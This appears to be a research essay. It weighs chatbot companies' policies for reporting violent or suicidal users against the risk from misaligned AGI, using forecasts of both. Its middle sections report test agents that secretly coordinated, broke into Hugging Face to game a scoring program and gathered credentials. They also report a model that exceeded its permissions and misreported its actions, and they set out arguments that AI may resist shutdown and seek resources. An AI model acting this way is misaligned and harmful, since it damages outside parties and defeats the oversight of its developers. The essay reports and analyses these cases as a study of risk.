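By the end of the process, most reports would be right, which is a large improvement. But the process would miss more than a third of the planners, and the detector would have initially flagged about 72% of those missed. If one of these flagged planners carried out an attack, journalists and lawyers would find that the company had "known" about that person, but they would not see the 119,880 harmless people whom the same process had correctly cleared.

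The last row depends heavily on whether earlier sessions offer new evidence. Someone who asks about crowds today and bought a gun last month looks different from someone who only asks about crowds. But a crime writer may have months of conversations about murder, and so may a teenager who is obsessed with massacres but will never commit one. If the history let investigators clear only half of the remaining innocent users, 600 innocent users would be left and about 52% of reports would be right.

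If the detector had the same error rate on a new set of users every week, it would wrongly flag about 6.2 million people a year. Checking those flags at ten minutes each would take roughly 500 full-time reviewers. The largest companies could afford that, but strangers would be reading the private conversations of 120,000 innocent people a week.

Calling some of these alarms "false" is also too simple. The Texas teenager may never have intended to shoot anyone, in which case the calculation would count his alarm as an error. Most parents would still want to know, and a good threat assessment team might help him without accusing him of anything.

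### Would reporting do more good than harm?

Reporting a user can lead the police to act before anybody is hurt. In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and then himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the local police, and they arrested him. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean news report, 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026). His lawyer said he did not own the guns he had described, so nobody can be sure he would have carried out his threat. But he had recorded the places she went, and waiting for proof would have put her at risk.

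Nearly half of American mass shooters told someone about their plans. If some future attackers tell a chatbot instead, the company may be the only one able to act. A ban alone is a poor response because it doesn't take away a gun or offer help, and if the user moves to a competitor, the company that knew about the danger can no longer see the user's messages.

The strongest objection concerns privacy. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026) that a conversation with a chatbot resembles a private message more than a public post. Canada's earlier online harms bill exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. Geist says a duty to report dangerous chats would almost inevitably mean analysing private exchanges, which the earlier bill was deliberately written to avoid.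 OpenAI already scans for violence, so a duty to report what it finds would add less surveillance there than at a company that doesn't scan.

Police can also make things worse. Officers who arrive expecting a would-be killer may find a frightened teenager, and American police have killed people in mental health crises during welfare checks. In some countries, a user who writes angrily about the government could face prison if a company reported him. A global company therefore can't simply report every threat to the local police in every country.

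The errors might affect some groups more than others. In a 2019 study of hate-speech data, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. A detector that misread slang or song lyrics in the same way would send police disproportionately to some communities, though the study doesn't show that OpenAI's systems are biased. Human reviewers could correct these mistakes, but they could also make the same ones.

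Finally, people may stop talking about violent thoughts if they fear being reported. The best evidence comes from therapy. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients hid their violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. An effect that large is hard to believe, since only a small share of killers are in therapy, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. Still, the study raises the possibility that a duty to warn could lead to more deaths. Chatbot users could leave more easily than patients, because they can switch to an open-weight model in minutes. However, keeping users talking does little good if the chatbot validates their violent fantasies.

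These arguments are reasons for companies to report a small number of users after careful review, and strong reasons against a law requiring them to report every violent conversation. A plan with no date or named victim can still be serious enough to report. By that standard, OpenAI should have contacted the police in June 2025, as it now accepts, though nobody knows whether the call would have prevented the attack.

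### Who should set the threshold?

AI companies already warn the police about dangerous users. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. If the figures count the same thing, that is at least 27 times the rate of 15 to 30 a year that the Wall Street Journal reported. But OpenAI gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), and no baseline, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). To be useful, the report would have to include how many accounts reviewers examined, how many referrals involved a real danger, and how many attackers the company missed.

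Other companies have published less. Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police within six weeks in 2026 but had no public threshold for doing so, according to a consultant's blog post, Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026).

Outsiders have had trouble checking how OpenAI handles dangerous users. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company in September to hand over documents about its policies and its dealings with Van Rootselaar, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026), cybersecurity specialist David Bruno argues that reporting everything would overwhelm the police, but that the public can't tell whether the system works if it relies on a private threshold for reporting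 that nobody can examine.

An independent body could assess the hardest cases. Companies would send it conversations that their own reviewers found worrying, and specialists in threat assessment would decide whether to involve the police, a school, a doctor or nobody. The body could also notice when someone banned by one company started using another's product, and it would have no commercial interest in the decision. Child protection offers a partial precedent. American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports on to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. But that material is usually illegal in itself, while a violent conversation usually isn't, so assessing a conversation would need far more judgement.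 The body would also hold very private conversations, so it would need strict rules on who could see them and for how long.

Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would create a digital safety regulator. Chatbots would need measures to reduce the risk of harmful content and crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*). Bruno describes a duty to interrupt some crisis conversations and direct the user to human help, but mentions no duty to call the police. In October the justice department listed protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages (Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34*, 2026). Officials expected the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up (CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*), so the bill may change little before 2029.

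British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge deaths. It may examine how AI companies share information with the police, according to *As the Nation Mourns, A Coroner's Inquest Begins*, published by the partisan newsletter The Opposition News Network. The jury can recommend changes but not assign blame, and the coroner set no start date. In the United States, California and New York laws require companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. These laws cover referring users to crisis services, not reporting anyone to the police.

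### Why companies handle suicide differently

OpenAI decided in 2025 not to refer suicidal users to the police automatically, out of respect for their privacy, but reserved the right to report threats against other people (CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*). Under its April 2026 policy, ChatGPT gives suicidal users local crisis resources, encourages them to contact someone they trust and, in the most serious cases, directs them to emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress, but the parents can't read the teenager's conversations. Altman wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18 or, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

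OpenAI has developed a feature for adults that alerts a contact the user chose in advance. OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) notes that a false alert could still violate someone's privacy and cause distress. But the user has agreed to the arrangement, and a visit from a worried friend is usually less frightening than one from the police.

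The law makes a similar distinction between threats to others and the risk of suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenspan* (1978), a California appeal court declined to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to a psychiatrist who had not told a patient's parents that she was suicidal. When someone threatens another person, the possible victim can't take precautions without a warning. With suicide, the person in danger is the one who confided, and losing their trust may mean losing the best chance to help them.

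If about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, reporting 1% of them to the police would mean about 175,000 referrals a quarter, compared with the 200 or so that OpenAI makes now. Most of the people reported would not have died that week. Crisis lines are a better model, because their counsellors resolve most calls by talking and send emergency services to only a small minority of callers.

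Some families want companies to intervene more firmly. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025, is asking a California court to make OpenAI stop all conversations about self-harm and submit to independent safety audits. Stopping a conversation could cut someone off in a crisis, as overcautious filters already do, so it would be safer to connect them to a human counsellor first.

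The two policies are hard to keep separate when someone is a danger both to themselves and to others. The Florida man planned to kill his former girlfriend and then himself, and about seven in ten American mass shooters were suicidal before or during the attack. A reviewer who treats such a conversation only as a suicide risk could miss the danger to others. But nearly all suicidal people are no threat to anyone else, so despair alone should never be grounds for reporting someone to the police.

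## Why might misaligned AGI be the greater danger?

Misuse starts with a person, and most people who want to kill on a large scale lack the skill, patience or secrecy to do it. The fear about misaligned AGI is that a system might have all three. Nobody has built such a system, so the case rests on an argument about how it would probably behave. The argument has four premises:

1. People will eventually build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
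2. The goals of such a system may differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help the system achieve almost any goal.
4. Once it started to do these things, people might be unable to stop it or correct the mistake.

If all four are true, humanity could permanently lose control of its future, or die out. Having a "goal" here means only steering towards some outcome, as a chess program steers towards checkmate, and doesn't imply consciousness.

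### Where the argument comes from

The third premise is the least obvious. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro defended it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this even without hostility, because it can't win at chess while switched off and more computing power would help it play better.

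Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not automatically care about people. He also argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for nearly every final goal. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) retells his best-known example, in which a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips takes resources from everything else and then fights the people who would want to stop it.

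Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung restated the argument in 2025. They call it credible given the current state of research, but think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

The second premise comes from the way developers train AI systems. They reward good results instead of writing out a system's goals, and the system may learn something else that earns the same reward. In one case, a program learning to play a boat-racing game kept circling and hitting the same targets, because it earned points for the targets and not for finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. The argument is that the same kind of error, though harmless in a game, could be disastrous in a system that people couldn't overrule.

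### Three differences from misuse

First, a misaligned AGI would itself be a highly capable adversary. Much of the protection against human attackers comes from their weaknesses, such as poor judgement or a tendency to tell others their plans. A system better than people at planning and persuasion might make few such mistakes, and it could look for gaps in the safeguards against it.

Extinction is also possible. Most human attackers want some people to survive, but a system pursuing an unrelated goal might have no reason to keep anyone alive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also count outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their influence over the future.

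Finally, people might not get a second chance to make AGI safe. Societies usually make dangerous technology safer by learning from disasters, but if an AI system took control, nobody could change the rules afterwards.

An engineered pandemic could share the last two features, so they separate misalignment from shootings, bombings and suicides but not from the very worst misuse. The lack of a second attempt applies only to the final failure. Smaller failures may come first and teach people something, as several did in 2026.

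### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents still discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

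The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then resumed attacking OpenAI's research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led staff to discover what had happened.

METR's investigators read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be finding out how the automatic scoring program worked, which could have let agents trick it into passing them. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test, which had made the answers look like their main goal.

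Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check their method and fail them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the attack did not raise their scores.

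Some agents read the messages, described the attack as unethical and refused to take part. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

METR's finding about motive is the best available, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity, and had to rely on AI tools they describe as often unreliable for much of the analysis. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they say it made no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions. An agent's written reasoning also may not fully reflect what produces its behaviour.

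### The model that OpenAI shelved

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

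On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first and did not always report its actions accurately, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within limits and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. The trade-off matters for the second premise because customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, and some obstacles are deliberate safeguards. A developer could make a model less safe by making it more useful, without anyone intending harm.

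Tests also give conflicting results on whether newer models are safer. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own simulations and found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, Mint reports. A model can evidently learn to avoid one kind of overreach and still be prone to another.

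### What these incidents say about the argument

The incidents show that present AI systems sometimes take serious, unauthorised action against real companies, even when their reasoning includes a statement that the action is out of bounds. This fairly directly supports the second premise. OpenAI found that more complex kinds of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. It thinks this may have contributed to the attack.

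The support for the third premise is weaker. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This resembles Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot, which breaks into other machines to help it win. OpenAI had said early on that the models had no malicious intent, but this is only limited reassurance because the argument doesn't depend on malice.

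Still, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the reports suggests that they wanted power over people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some ended their own runs to give the others information about the scoring program. These agents were evidently not trying to stay in operation at any cost. That is compatible with Omohundro's reasoning, because survival is useful to such a system only when it serves the system's goal.

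The incidents also don't show that these systems could cause a catastrophe. No one was reported hurt, and once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and locked the main model away. It had run the tests without precautions that it uses elsewhere. The company estimates that its usual monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

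Misuse and misalignment are both present dangers that could become much larger, though they may never do so. After 2026, people can no longer cleanly separate them by calling misuse the present danger and misalignment the future one. Misaligned behaviour has already led to break-ins at real companies, while an engineered pandemic, the worst kind of misuse, has not happened. As far as is known, the agents that broke into companies have killed nobody, but people who used chatbots have killed others.

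### When might AGI arrive?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. It is best known for its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports that all six authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

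In late July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, forecast the "first general AI system" for October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives much later median dates from its panel, 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

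| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is forecast | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050 |

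Different definitions explain part of the gap of more than 20 years. A system could be excellent at AI research before it could do everything else, whereas the institute's definition requires AI to beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the forecasters also disagree about what happens once AI is excellent at AI research. The AI Futures Project expects such systems to speed up all further progress, so that the harder milestones follow quickly.

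The institute's panel also answered before the evidence that changed many forecasts in November came out. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The magazine adds that even most people who worry about AI takeover expect the extreme risks to be years rather than months away.

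Some people who take short timelines seriously also think the reaction went too far. The newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating it as the expected outcome.

The strongest reason to doubt the early dates is the gap between AI's performance on tests and in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with forecasts of how long a task AI can complete. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam thinks the forecasts rely too heavily on tests with clear right answers, because real work is messier.

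METR measured Anthropic's progress by scores on well-specified tests, so this objection also applies to METR's estimate. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The optimistic and sceptical evidence therefore comes largely from different companies, and both could be accurate for the companies they cover. Because so much is disputed, it would be risky to plan around either 2027 or 2050.

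### Can today's methods get there?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. In a 2023 paper that Brookings quotes, he and Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". In their view, much of what people know about the world comes from acting in it and was never put into words. In a survey published in March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI.

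One reply is that leading systems now learn from images as well as language, and by trial and error on tasks such as writing software. This only partly answers the objection, because such training is still very different from a child's experience of the physical world. A system might become superhuman at mathematics and programming but remain poor at things most people find easy.

Another reply is that the first premise doesn't depend on language models. LeCun himself said in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades", so his disagreement is about method and timing. If another approach works, the rest of the argument applies to it too.

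Some of the sceptics' evidence is also out of date. In July 2025, Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By August 2026, Anthropic's systems were doing 26% of its in-house AI research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to a University of Cambridge paper described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both are companies' judgements of their own systems, and research under human supervision is still well short of AGI, but they make it hard to argue that AI contributes nothing to its own development.

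Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method is much quicker than turning it into useful products and getting organisations such as hospitals and power companies to reorganise and adopt them. That slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy in a year or two. It is less reassuring about misalignment, since the July agents did their damage during an internal test, before anyone had adopted the main model.

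### Would it misunderstand us, or seek power?

One objection to the paper-clip story is that a system clever enough to take over the world would surely understand that nobody wanted that many paper clips. Narayanan and Kapoor make the more practical argument that a system has to prove itself on less important work before people trust it with anything important, and one that took instructions absurdly literally would fail early on.

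In the July incident, several agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then joined in. They seem to have understood what OpenAI wanted without being guided by it, which suggests that misunderstanding may not be the main problem. Tests of comprehension would not catch this, and a system that understood what its examiners were looking for might pass other tests too. But some agents refused, so the training had at least partly worked.

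Philosophers have also questioned whether an AI system would seek extreme power. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that an action should be judged by how much it helps compared with the alternatives. A moderate amount of money or computing power may be nearly as useful as a vast amount, while taking over the world has drawbacks and could fail. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system. They also distinguish goals with a natural end, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, which more resources always help to advance. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals.

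Given this exchange, the third premise seems true of some systems but not others. An agent with a small task, a deadline and a limited budget has little reason to take over anything, while one told to increase a company's profits indefinitely has more. However, the July agents had narrow tasks with a clear end and still broke into another company. They weren't seeking unlimited power, but they went much further than their tasks seemed to require.

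A second objection is that AI systems may not pursue a single goal. Training might instead give them a collection of habits that different situations trigger, much as people often act from habit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that AGI would have to be able to plan, since planning is so useful, and that a system able to plan would notice when power would help. Seeking power could itself be one of these habits, if training had rewarded it. That is plausible, but a system whose habits conflicted might also be easier to stop. OpenAI found that the July agents got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause.

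### Could people still step in?

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because people have so far been able to correct every AI system they have built. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligent system would presumably know this and want to keep people alive. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation all ran automatically. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time, since robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and they think each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

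This is a strong argument against sudden extinction but a weaker one against a gradual loss of control, because a system that needed people could cooperate with them, pay them or deceive them until it no longer needed them. Richards and colleagues reply that the way to prevent manipulation is to work on the AI manipulation and scams that already exist. That would help, though defences against today's scams might not work against a much more capable system.

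Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without perfectly aligning it. They recommend familiar measures, such as monitoring, giving each system only the access it needs, and building in ways to shut it down. In their view, a system's power depends on what people allow it to do as well as on its intelligence.

The July agents obtained access that nobody had given them, which counts against that last point. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a security failure with an ordinary fix, since the usual monitoring was off. The disagreement then depends on whether safeguards will improve as fast as the systems they are supposed to contain. Defenders can use AI too, and may have more of it than any single misaligned system, but they have to notice a problem before they can respond. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet,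 and the leaders who handled the next security incident, in early July, did not understand what this meant.

OpenAI's response is some of the best evidence that people can still correct mistakes. It paused training, strengthened its monitoring and shelved a model it had planned to sell. But seven weeks later, in close competition with Anthropic, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. It had also recently restarted training with the models' internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new safeguards may well be good enough for these models. If they aren't, OpenAI could probably still withdraw the models and repair most of the damage. The fourth premise concerns a later system that could prevent its developer from doing this, and nobody knows how much warning there would be before such a system existed.

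## How large is each risk, as far as it can be estimated?

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people comes to ten expected deaths, although either 1,000 people or nobody will die. Researchers can use expected harm to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one. For the worst outcomes of AI, nobody has measured the probability or the harm, so researchers ask experts and experienced forecasters for their best guesses.

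### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The most detailed forecasts of misuse are about epidemics. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, collects estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. That rose to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

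Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply one such epidemic about every 67 years instead of every 333. But participants who expected the milestone in the 2030s may have been imagining a system far more capable in other ways too, so they might not have kept their annual estimate of 1.5% once they knew o3 had passed.

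Later evidence also suggests that 1.5% is too high for the models of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters a similar question before and after they learned that AI had not clearly helped beginners in the laboratory trial. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These figures cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, because the question counted both as "human-caused". The forecasters also disagreed widely in the first round, when a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

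The experts in the 2025 study thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. They considered a separate scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (attempts to get around safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase attributed to AI. This drop was estimated only for the influenza scenario, so it can't simply be subtracted from the 1.5%.

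*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a simple model based on historical cases and expert opinion. The model assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. In a second version, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, so the result is sensitive to modest changes in the assumptions.

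### Forecasts of disaster from advanced AI

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disasters by 2100 and tried to persuade each other. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The figures for pathogens come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The experts in each row are specialists in that danger.

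| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still useful because the same superforecasters judged both dangers. They thought AI was 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. By their medians, about one pathogen catastrophe in 80 would kill everyone, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six. They evidently expected a pandemic to leave survivors and were much less sure that an AI catastrophe would. However, the two categories overlap, since a catastrophe caused by a pathogen that someone used AI to make could count as both.

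It isn't obvious which group to believe. In the laboratory trial, 5% of beginners with AI finished the core tasks. Virologists' median prediction was 40%, and superforecasters' predictions were much closer to the result. But superforecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the tournament, they gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters have so far tended to underestimate how well AI does on tests, though in the laboratory trial they overestimated what people could do with it.

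AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 it asked them how likely future AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart's peer-reviewed account of the survey reports that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

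The survey estimates depend on how the question is worded, which is a reason for caution. A different group of respondents to the 2023 survey was asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, although a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes an even larger effect in the same survey's questions about timing, where two descriptions of human-level AI produced median dates more than 69 years apart.

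The 2024 results may show more concern. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania quotes a survey from December 2024, probably the one by AI Impacts, in which the median estimate for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair reading of the numbers, although even with this spread, few of the researchers think the danger is negligible.

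More recent forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI could by then match or beat the best people at both mental and physical work. In the second case, the forecast for such a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. These forecasts cover misuse as well as misalignment, and most of humanity could survive the event they describe.

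The estimate that has received the most attention came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

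Both criticisms are right that Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief. If he is wrong, nobody will be able to show it for ten years. But the same is true of a confident claim that the chance is zero. Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing events that have never happened, and in doing so they act as though they had a probability, even if they refuse to state one.

### One panel on both dangers

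*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that asked the same panel about both misuse and misalignment. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This one ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

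On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations did nothing beyond their existing practices, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. This category covers people who use AI to develop weapons or malware, or to cause mass harm. For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, precautions lowered the estimate from about 17% to 9%. Weapons and cyberattacks, competition between developers and false information were among the top five risks for average severity, but misalignment was not. Weapons and cyberattacks also came first when all the experts chose their top three concerns, with 26.8%.

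The 21% estimate covers more than massacres. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion with nobody dead, or a worldwide loss of privacy, so a wave of very expensive cyberattacks would qualify. Several of the experts' other answers also look too high. They gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years even with precautions. The format may be partly responsible, because people tend to spread points across whatever boxes they are given, and an even split would put 20% in each.

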